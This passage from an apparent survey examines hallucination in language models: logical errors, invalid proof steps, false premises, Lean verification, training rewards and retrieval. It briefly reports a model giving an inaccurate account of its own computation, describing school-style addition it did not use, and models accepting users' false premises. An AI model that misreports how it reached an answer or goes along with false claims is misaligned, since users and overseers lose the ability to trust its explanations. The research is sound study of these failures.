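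Other definitions are broader. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes unsupported inferences in any output that looks logical. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, go further and include any unreliable inference, not just formal logical errors. An unreasonable conclusion drawn from a misread context counts, for example. Under their definition, the advice to walk to the car wash is a logic-based hallucination, even though it comes from a shortcut association rather than a faulty deduction.

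The broad definition suits ordinary conversation, where people distinguish good arguments from bad ones even though few are valid. But annotators will disagree more often about what is unreasonable than about what is invalid, and the definition groups together errors that need different fixes.

Even the narrow definition can be hard to apply. *HalluClear* (2026), which studies agents that operate apps through the screen, describes an agent that reasoned that it had to go back to reach some meeting information, and then clicked "Back". The paper classes this as a logical error because going back had no bearing on reaching the information. One could equally call it a factual error, since clicking "Back" followed from the agent's false premise about where the information was.

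### Four kinds of faulty argument

An invalid step is easy to see when the subject is familiar. Everyone in an office has a birthday, but it does not follow that everyone has the same birthday. The same mistake is common in proofs about functions, where each point may have a number that works for it even though no single number works for all of them. The mistake can go unnoticed there because the invalid sentence sounds like the correct one.

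An argument can also depend on an unstated assumption. Suppose a model writes that a flight leaving London at 9:00 and taking two hours lands in Berlin at 11:00 local time. This assumes that the two cities keep the same time, but Berlin is an hour ahead, so the flight lands at 12:00. The argument is invalid as written. Adding the assumption makes it valid but gives it a false premise, so whether the error is logical or factual depends partly on how much of the argument the model wrote down. Every ordinary argument leaves some assumptions out, which is a fault only when a missing assumption is false or the reader has no reason to accept it.

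Sometimes the false premise comes from the user. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests models with routine requests that contain a mistake. In one, the user asks for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize acceptance speech "for his theory of relativity", but Einstein won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. In another, the user asks why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion. A model that complies may reason well from the false premise, but it has accepted a claim it should have corrected.

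A different problem arises when a model's explanation does not match the way it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

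The answer is right and the school method is valid, so the explanation contains no bad inference, but it misdescribes the model's own computation. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and had separately learned to do addition. Someone who checks the written steps of an unfaithful explanation like this has not checked the process that produced the answer, and that process might fail on another sum where the school method would work.

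### HalluGuard's two terms

In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to separate errors of knowledge from errors of reasoning mathematically. They represent each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. Let u\* be the point for the correct answer and u the point for the model's answer. The model's answers would vary somewhat if it were asked repeatedly, so let ū be the average of their points.

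The error is the distance from u\* to u. Adding and subtracting ū changes nothing, so

u\* − u = (u\* − ū) + (ū − u).

The triangle inequality states that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. It follows that

‖u\* − u‖ ≤ ‖u\* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖,

where the double bars stand for length. Zeng and colleagues call the first distance on the right the data-driven term and the second the reasoning-driven term.

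Suppose the correct answer is at (0, 0), the average answer at (3, 0) and the answer the model happens to give at (3, 4). The data-driven term is 3, the reasoning-driven term is 4, and the error is 5, which is less than their sum. If the model had given the correct answer, both terms would be 3 and the error would be zero.

The inequality is correct, but the names of its terms are misleading. The data-driven term measures how far the model is off on average, and the reasoning-driven term measures how much one answer differs from that average. If a model always argued in the same words that 9 is prime because it is odd, its answers would not vary, so all of the error would count as data-driven even though the fault is a bad inference. If a model guessed a different birthday for Tilda Varrow each time, much of the error would count as reasoning-driven even though the model had done no reasoning.

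Zeng and colleagues then derive an upper bound on the reasoning-driven term:

‖u − ū‖ ≤ |L| × exp(−Kε²/C) × α(e^{βT} − 1).

T is the length of the output, |L| and K are both the number of responses sampled, ε is an error tolerance, and α and C are constants. β sets the rate of exponential growth. A small disturbance in the model's internal state at one step affects the next step. If each step can enlarge a disturbance by at most a factor of σ, then T steps can enlarge it by at most σᵀ, which equals e^{βT} where β = ln σ. With σ at 1.1, the limit is about 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100.

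They conclude that reasoning-driven hallucinations grow exponentially with length, but this does not follow from the bound. An upper bound limits how large an error can be without showing that any error comes near the limit. Suppose 50 of the 100 steps enlarge a disturbance by a factor of 1.1 and the other 50 shrink it by the same factor. The disturbance ends at its original size, but the bound still allows it to grow by a factor of 13,800. They state in their appendix that a disturbance grows at the maximum rate only if every step enlarges it as much as possible and all the steps push in matching directions. To show that real errors grow exponentially, researchers would have to measure errors in outputs of different lengths.

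Zeng and colleagues built a detection score, HalluGuard, from this theory and tested it on models such as Llama 2 and QwQ-32B. Given one hallucinated answer and one that was not, the score ranked them correctly up to about 82 percent of the time on mathematics problems and 85 percent on questions about supplied documents, compared with 50 percent by chance. It also beat 11 other detection methods.

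Zeng and colleagues also sorted models' errors by type. On a set of instruction-following tasks, they attributed 88.9 percent of 3,499 errors to faulty reasoning and the rest to wrong facts. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, reasoning accounted for about 98 percent of errors. The published MATH-500 counts, 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, add up to 20 fewer than the stated total of 1,985, but the difference is too small to matter. Math problems usually contain all the facts a solver needs, so one would expect most errors to be in the reasoning.

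### Invalid steps in written proofs

In early 2025, language models were much better at finding answers than at proving them. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders marked models' full solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30 percent, and most scored below 5 percent.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models reach a correct answer through faulty steps by scoring the same solutions twice, once on the final answer alone and once on the answer and the steps together.

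| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% |

Fewer than one in ten of Grok 3 mini's correct answers had a sound derivation.

By early 2026, the errors had become harder to spot. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The models did almost perfectly on problems with a standard method, such as separating the variables in an equation. In analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus, they often averaged about 0.88. But many of their proofs scored 0.75, the score for a proof with the right structure and a plausible argument but a subtle, fatal gap. An average can obscure these failures. If half of a model's proofs scored 1 and the other half 0.75, its average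 would be 0.875, although half had failed.

Graders also have to decide how serious a gap must be for a proof to fail. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, experts who graded AI proofs of research problems at Harvard in June 2026 accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Mathematics journals apply much the same standard when they accept a paper with minor revisions. A proof with an invalid step can pass under this rule, and some of the answers were borderline.

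### False premises in the question

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will offer proofs of false statements. It starts with theorems from advanced competitions. A language model altered each one into a plausible but false version, and an expert checked the results. The best response disproves the altered statement and recovers the original theorem, while the worst gives a convincing proof of the false statement, which must contain an error. The paper also tries several remedies, none of which eliminates the false proofs.

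Impossible problems outside pure mathematics produce a similar failure. Suppose a user asks for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a diagonal of 6. Using the two sides gives 14, while using the side of 3 and the diagonal gives about 16.4. Each calculation is correct, but no such rectangle exists, because sides of 3 and 4 make a diagonal of 5. When premises contradict each other, checking the steps of a single calculation does not reveal the contradiction.

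In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a normal version and one that a changed value or assumption made physically impossible. The prompts did not warn of a possible flaw, but they let the model report that it could not solve the problem. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies (13 percent). As in the car-wash tests with requests that cannot work, a model sometimes noticed the flaw but continued anyway.

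Yang and Wang later retested four models from one company, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer normal ones. A model can always avoid accepting false premises by rejecting more questions, so a rejection rate means little without the results on normal problems.

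*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes such a control. It tested a language model small enough to run on a personal device. The model made up answers to 69.1 percent of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. It wrongly declined only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions. The paper's figures imply that comparable models made up answers to about 26 percent (Gemma), 13 percent (Llama) and 7 percent (Ministral) of the same false-premise questions, so small size does not explain the high rate.

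Accepting a premise is sometimes right. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported premises to the questions in school arithmetic problems. Suppose, for example, that a problem says Ana works seven hours but does not mention her pay. If the question is what she earns, a model replies that information is missing. If the question is what she earns given that her pay is $6 an hour, the model answers $42, although the original problem does not support the $6. The models reported missing information when it stopped them from answering, but not when the question supplied a usable number.

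The paper does not treat this as a failure of logic, because a person who says "given that her pay is $6" is usually entitled to set the terms. The $42 follows validly if the answer is understood to assume the $6. Accepting the given number becomes risky when it comes from a web page or another AI agent, neither of which has the authority to stipulate Ana's pay.

### What a proof checker verifies

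A proof checker can rule out invalid steps. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains that he uses Lean mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics that new proofs can build on. He adds that mathematicians can now verify their own papers in Lean with the help of AI.

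Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The Lean definition of "odd" states that n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The proof multiplies this by itself:

n × n = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

This has the form the definition requires, so n × n is odd. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already accepted. If a model wrote 4k² − 4k + 1 by mistake, the kernel would reject the step. The support for the theorem comes from this check, regardless of how fluent or confident the model's output sounds or whether the model guessed the proof.

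In August 2026, Lean's developers described a soundness bug, a fault that could let the program accept a proof of something false. A Lean file can also contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or an extra axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, therefore recommends running certain tests on AI-written code before relying on it. A Lean proof that passes these tests is much better evidence than a written argument that merely looks right.

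### Machine-checked results in 2026

AI models now solve major open problems in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model ten problems whose main result had not improved in at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that the model solved all ten for less than $2,000 each, and that OpenAI published Lean versions. The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon also settled a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered a $1,000 prize, using a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote.

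A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63 percent and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The solutions cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and other specialists in computer-checked proof, describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems in both ordinary mathematical prose and formal code.

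OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

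The withdrawals show how a logical hallucination can spread. The reasoning in the two dependent papers could have been perfect and they would still have failed, because the construction they relied on came from an invalid step. Lean would have rejected that step. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs out of 722 are still few by the standards of early 2025, when most models could barely write a correct olympiad proof. Errors may remain in the papers that nobody has formalised, and finding them depends on experts reading the arguments.

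### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defining "odd" in Lean leaves out the "+ 1", so that n counts as odd if n = 2k. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd still has a correct proof, since (2k) × (2k) = 2 × 2k². Lean accepts it, and the theorem's label is true in ordinary English, but the proof is about even numbers.

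The code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise. It supplied the code that went with each paper, and some of that code was apparently unfinished. The main theorems in those papers may well be correct, but they have not been checked in Lean.

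Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that nobody had run its recommended tests systematically on the release. Comparing a formal statement with the original problem is much less work than checking a whole proof, because the reader can skip the proof steps and look only at the theorem and the definitions it uses. But the reader must understand the problem, and can easily miss an error in a definition several layers down.

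### Explicit models outside mathematics

Few everyday problems are defined precisely enough for Lean, but a language model can still write down the terms of a problem before solving it. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) first prompt the model to list the things involved, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints, and forbid it to propose a solution. In a second prompt, they ask for a plan that uses only what is on the list.

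Suppose a patient takes two medicines that must be taken at least four hours apart, one of them with a meal. The first prompt should get the model to list both constraints. If the plan then puts the medicines two hours apart, anyone can see the conflict by comparing the plan with the list. Without a list, the model might stop applying the four-hour rule halfway through its reasoning.

Kumar and Rana compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with ReAct, in which a model alternates reasoning with actions such as searches. The tasks included scheduling medication, planning routes and solving logic puzzles. They rated constraint violations "low" for their method, "medium-low" for ReAct and "medium" for chain of thought. They rated unstated assumptions "rare", "occasional" and "frequent", respectively.

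These results are weak evidence because Kumar and Rana chose and rated the examples themselves, and the ratings are words instead of counts. Their third measure, structural clarity, also favours a method that begins by writing out a structure. Jo's car-wash experiment, in which a similar instruction greatly raised accuracy, is stronger evidence for a related idea, but it used only one question.

Kumar and Rana also argue that many planning failures come from a poor representation of the problem rather than poor reasoning. If so, writing the representation down helps only when it is correct. If the list omits the rule about meals, a plan can satisfy every item and still be wrong for the patient, just as a Lean proof can be valid even though the numbers it uses are wrong.

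*OptArgus* (2026) is a system built to detect such mismatches when language models turn a written task into an optimisation problem for a solver, a program that finds the best values under given constraints. It classifies errors in translating the task into mathematics and the mathematics into code. The paper notes that a problem can be solvable and still not match the original task. For example, suppose a factory wants the cheapest way to make at least 100 chairs. If the model writes "at most 100", the solver will correctly find that the cheapest plan is to make none. A manager would notice that error immediately, but might miss the same slip in one of several hundred constraints, because the resulting plan could look reasonable.

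## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes claims better grounded

Reasoning step by step before answering gives a model a chance to recall relevant facts and catch its own mistakes, so its claims might be better supported. But any step can introduce a false claim that later steps build on, so longer reasoning might also produce more hallucinations. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

### The PersonQA results

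The worry became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report on two new thinking models. It compared them with o1, an earlier thinking model, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

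The last column is calculated by assuming that both published rates are shares of all the questions. If so, o3 gave about 29 more answers than o1 per 100 questions, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The company had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge.

The figures are weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because o1 also thinks before answering. A reposted news story, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 19 percent for GPT-4.5 and 30 percent for GPT-4o, neither of which thinks before answering. One thinking model hallucinated less than both, and another hallucinated slightly more than GPT-4o. Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines and could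 find no further details of the test.

The system card for GPT-5.2 reports a different test, with prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, 1.1 percent of claims were incorrect for GPT-5, 1.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2, all with thinking enabled. The models made at least one major error in 7.3, 8.8 and 5.8 percent of their responses, respectively. These rates are not comparable with the PersonQA rates. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against combining scores from different tests into one ranking.

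### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often teach models to think by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this can reinforce false claims made on the way to a correct answer. Suppose a training question asks how old Dorothy Hodgkin turned in the year the Royal Society elected her. She was born in 1910 and elected in 1947, so the answer is 37. The model writes:

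- Hodgkin was born in 1912.
- The society elected her in 1949.
- So she turned 37 that year.

Both dates are two years late, so the errors cancel out and the answer earns full marks.

In a common training method, the model generates a group of responses to each question. If response i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the Hodgkin response is the only correct one in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73. The same advantage applies to every token in the response, so training also makes the false dates more likely.

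Li and Ng's alternative also checks each sentence against evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. For a response with N sentences z₁ to z_N, the total reward is

R = R_answer + (1/N) × Σ R_factuality(zⱼ).

The Hodgkin response now earns 1 + (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, while a correct response with only true sentences earns 2. The method also reverses the sign of the advantage for false sentences in above-average responses and for true sentences in below-average ones. Training therefore makes the false dates less likely even if the response scores above its group's average.

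Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with a step-level reward. Its accuracy rose from 48.0 to 83.0 percent on HaluEval-QA, where the model judges which of two answers is true, and from 35.7 to 75.5 percent on MATH-500. Training on the same data with a reward for the answer alone led to lower accuracy on both, which is good evidence that the step-level reward helped.

Their broader claim, that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, has weaker support. They compared six pairs of models, but in four pairs the thinking model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of its own. In their results, o1 also did better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

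In a more direct test, reported in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about supplied passages and rewarded only the answer. During training, the final answers became more faithful to the passages, but the reasoning became less faithful. To test whether unsupported steps could cause errors, the researchers took correct answers that the original model had reached through such steps and wrote new questions based on those steps. The model gave unfaithful answers to 59 percent of the new questions. That rate is inflated because the researchers wrote five candidates each time and kept the one that caused the most errors, but the result still shows that a false step that seems harmless in one answer can cause a wrong answer elsewhere.

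Nie and colleagues also retested Li and Ng's method on this model. Compared with rewarding only the answer, it raised the average accuracy score from 38.7 to 54.2 but lowered the share of faithful answers from 77.3 to 69.5 percent. Nie and colleagues' own method, which cuts the thinking off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, did better on both measures. All their training experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

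### Full and partial training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, concluded that the effect of reasoning on hallucination depends on the whole training process. They compared 12 thinking models with non-thinking counterparts on two sets of factual questions. Four of the thinking models had supervised fine-tuning on long written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. The others had only one of the two. The table shows six of the comparisons, with accuracy before and after the arrow.

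| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5% | 76.8 → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7% | 61.1 → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9% | 64.1 → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8% | 45.4 → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4% | 64.1 → 63.0% |
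| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9% | 63.2 → 47.2% |

All four fully trained models improved on both sets. The three with only reinforcement learning all got worse on TriviaQA, and the five with only fine-tuning all got worse on average. Yao and colleagues point to two behaviors that were more common after partial training. Some models repeated the same flawed idea in different words, and some gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

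The two papers report opposite results even for the same models. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests but lost on all three of Li and Ng's. On HaluEval-QA, for example, R1 scored 51.8 percent and V3 scored 70.6 percent. SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to produce a fact from memory, whereas HaluEval-QA presents it with a plausible falsehood. Reasoning might help R1 recall facts but also lead it to accept a falsehood, though neither paper tests this.

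Yao and colleagues also report only accuracy. When a model abstains less, its correct and wrong answers can both increase, as happened with o3. The accuracy results are therefore stronger evidence of increased recall in the fully trained models than of reduced hallucination.

Neither paper isolates the cause, because the models differ in their training data and rewards as well as in the stages they went through. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specific change improved reasoning and made factual claims less reliable, though such a trade-off may still exist. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also treat the effect of full training as disputed and cite evidence that longer thinking does not reliably improve factual accuracy. HalluWorld's mixed results are consistent with this.

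### How thinking brings out stored facts

The Qwen3-32B comparison best isolates the effect of thinking in the table because the weights stay the same and only the thinking changes. *Thinking to Recall* uses this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The researchers asked 2,000 factual questions, most requiring only a single fact, and collected up to 100 responses to each with thinking on and with thinking off.

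They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n responses are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. A model that answers correctly twice in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02, a pass@10 of about 0.19 and a pass@50 of about 0.75.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. If thinking only favoured answers that the model already gave fairly often, the gap should shrink, because enough attempts without thinking would also produce them. The researchers conclude that thinking lets models recall facts that they practically couldn't recall without it. Some of the gain could come from more varied guessing, because one lucky guess in 100 attempts counts as a success. For half of the questions, they reduced this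 risk by choosing question types with many possible answers, such as who wrote a given book.

Thinking helped about as much on simple questions as on complex ones, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from breaking a hard question into parts. The researchers therefore tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first was a computational buffer, or the extra computation that longer thinking allows. The researchers replaced the thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other set, EntityQuestions. To check whether the model might work better merely because it was in thinking mode, they also tried the phrase once. That helped less than repeating it, so length matters. On SimpleQA-Verified,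 though, more filler improved performance only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

The other explanation was factual priming, or help from related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. As a control, they used a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The facts helped considerably more than the filler, so their content matters as well as their length.

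For example, without thinking, the model misidentified the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt included the list it had written, but not its statement that Birendra was the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

The paper attributes most of the benefit of thinking to recalled facts, based on results over many attempts. On a single attempt, however, meaningless filler text produced most of the improvement that real thinking did. Real thinking scored 27.9 and 56.9 percent on two sets of questions nearly the same as those used to test filler.

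### False facts in the thinking

A model can also prime itself with facts it has made up. The researchers used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each response's reasoning, then compared responses whose facts were all true with those that had at least one false fact.

| Questions | Correct answers, all facts true | Correct answers, at least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
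| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain much of this gap, since they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared responses with and without false facts to the same question. They plotted the accuracy of the first group against that of the second and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears because some of the accuracies came from as few as ten responses, and the resulting noise also flattens a fitted line.

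A more basic objection, from Yu and colleagues, is that the researchers observed false facts but did not insert them. An unsure model may be more likely both to invent a fact and to answer wrongly, without one causing the other. The written thinking also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical thinking would directly test whether false facts cause wrong answers.

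False intermediate facts are still a useful warning sign. In a simulation, choosing only responses that recalled facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 percent, and requiring all those facts to be true raised it to 31.3 percent. On EntityQuestions, the same two steps raised accuracy from 56.9 to 58.4 and then 59.8 percent. But the selection relied on web search, so the improvement did not come from thinking alone, and a system that can search for every intermediate fact could also search for the answer.

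### How one false step spreads

Researchers call it snowballing when a model builds on an earlier error. Yu and colleagues describe a model that gave the remainder of 1,024 ÷ 33 as 29 instead of 1 and then used the 29 in later calculations.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves 29 | 1 |
| 2 | 2²⁰ is 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, and 29 × 29 = 841, which leaves 16 | 1 |
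| 3 | 2²¹ is 2 × 2²⁰, and 2 × 16 = 32, which leaves 32 | 2 |

The model makes one mistake, in step 1, but ends up with three false claims. Steps 2 and 3 follow correctly from what came before, so checking their logic doesn't reveal the error. To correct the answer, the model has to redo step 1 and every step that depends on it.

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to make a mistake. If it recalls 20 facts and each has an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. But longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to notice and discard mistakes, so length alone does not determine whether they accumulate.

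### Which errors thinking can repair

A model can correct the remainder without outside information, because it can calculate that 31 × 33 is 1,023. Thinking can also fix many recall failures, because the fact is already in the model's weights. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, it fixed 40 to 65 percent of them.

If a model has stored a fact wrongly, reasoning step by step may just bring up the error. A model that learned Tilda Varrow's birthday from the misprint will probably recall the misprinted date, 9 May, however long it reasons, unless it has also stored something that conflicts with that date.

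An encoding failure is even harder to fix. If the model never stored Varrow's birthday, it needs new evidence, because nothing else it has stored implies the date. Without that evidence, thinking can still help the model detect that it has no support for an answer and should abstain.

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models by rewarding true facts in their thinking. They also gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On 300 SimpleQA questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 percent, while its refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent. It answered 5 questions correctly both before and after the training.

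## Retrieval, search and tools as outside evidence

If a language model never stored Tilda Varrow's birthday, it cannot work the date out by reasoning, but a search might find the staff page that lists it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for text relevant to a question and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. According to the survey of remedies by Li and colleagues, researchers first saw RAG as a way to fill gaps left by pretraining and later found other uses. Developers can update a system's information by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and readers can trace an answer to its source.

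### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks an office assistant how old Varrow is, and the staff page gives her date of birth as 9 March 1990. A typical system goes through five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What happens | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | It leaves out the employer's name and finds a different Varrow |
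| Search | A search engine ranks documents by how well they match | The engine's index does not include the staff page |
| Selection | A program keeps the passages that seem most relevant | It keeps the paragraph about Varrow's job and drops the one with the date |
| Answer | The model reads the passages and writes a reply | It subtracts 1990 from the current year, although her birthday is still to come |
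| Citation | The model names a source for its claim | It links to the company's home page, which does not mention her birthday |

An error in the query, search or selection leaves the model without the date, and it should abstain. If it guesses instead and includes a link, the guess may look better supported than one without a link. Even with the right page in its context, the model can get the answer or citation wrong. If each of these five steps independently works 95 percent of the time, all five work about 77 percent of the time.

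Varrow's age takes one search to find, but some questions take several. To tell whether one film's director was older than another's, a system has to identify both directors before it can look up their birth dates. In ReAct, a method introduced in a 2022 paper, a model alternates between writing a thought, searching Wikipedia and reading the result. The paper compared this with reasoning without lookups. When the researchers read samples of wrong answers, invented facts were the most common fault without lookups and almost absent with them. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, such as repeating thoughts and searches in a loop, and some searches returned nothing useful. ReAct was better than unaided reasoning at checking claims and slightly worse at multi-step questions, and combining the two methods worked best.

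### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Suppose the context contains a news story reporting that the Louvre has lent the Mona Lisa to a museum in Lyon, and a user asks where the painting is. Nearly all the relevant training text places it in Paris, so the model may answer "Paris" despite the story. That answer is wrong if the story is accurate, but if the story is a hoax, the model's parametric knowledge is more reliable. A conflict policy specifies which source the model should use, but checking whether the model follows the policy requires a way to tell which source it used.

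One way is to change the document and see whether the answer changes. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, apply this idea to the model's probabilities. Let P(u) be the probability of the next token u when the context contains the retrieved documents, and Q(u) its probability when random documents replace them. Let k(u, v) be the similarity of two tokens, from 0 to 1. Their measure of how much the model uses its context is equivalent to

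E = Σ [P(u) − Q(u)] × [P(v) − Q(v)] × k(u, v),

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. Suppose "Lyon" and "Paris" are the only possible tokens and have a similarity of 0.7. If the story raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.1 to 0.8, E is 0.49 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.49 × 0.7, or about 0.29. If it raises the probability only to 0.2, E is 0.006, because the model has almost ignored the story.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the use of parametric knowledge separately, by reading off a provisional prediction at each layer of the network. If the final token becomes the favourite only in late layers, they infer that the model has been adding information from its weights. This gives a second measure, I. Their hallucination score for a token is

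H = λI − (1 − λ)E,

where λ sets the balance between the two measures. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the measures track what they are supposed to. Across four small models, the measure E was higher with retrieved documents than without them, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. The measure I was higher without documents, and higher for turning data into prose than for summarising. On the HalluRAG question set, the combined score identified the hallucinated answer in a pair more than 90 percent of the time.

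These checks used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small average difference would pass, and an average cannot show which source produced a particular word. A late change of prediction could also come from reasoning about the document instead of recalling a fact. E is also low whenever the two sources agree. If the story had placed the Mona Lisa in Paris, the model would have favoured "Paris" with or without the story, so E would be near zero even though the document fully supports the answer. The method is therefore better for flagging answers to check than for determining where a claim came from.

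### Real sources that do not support the claim

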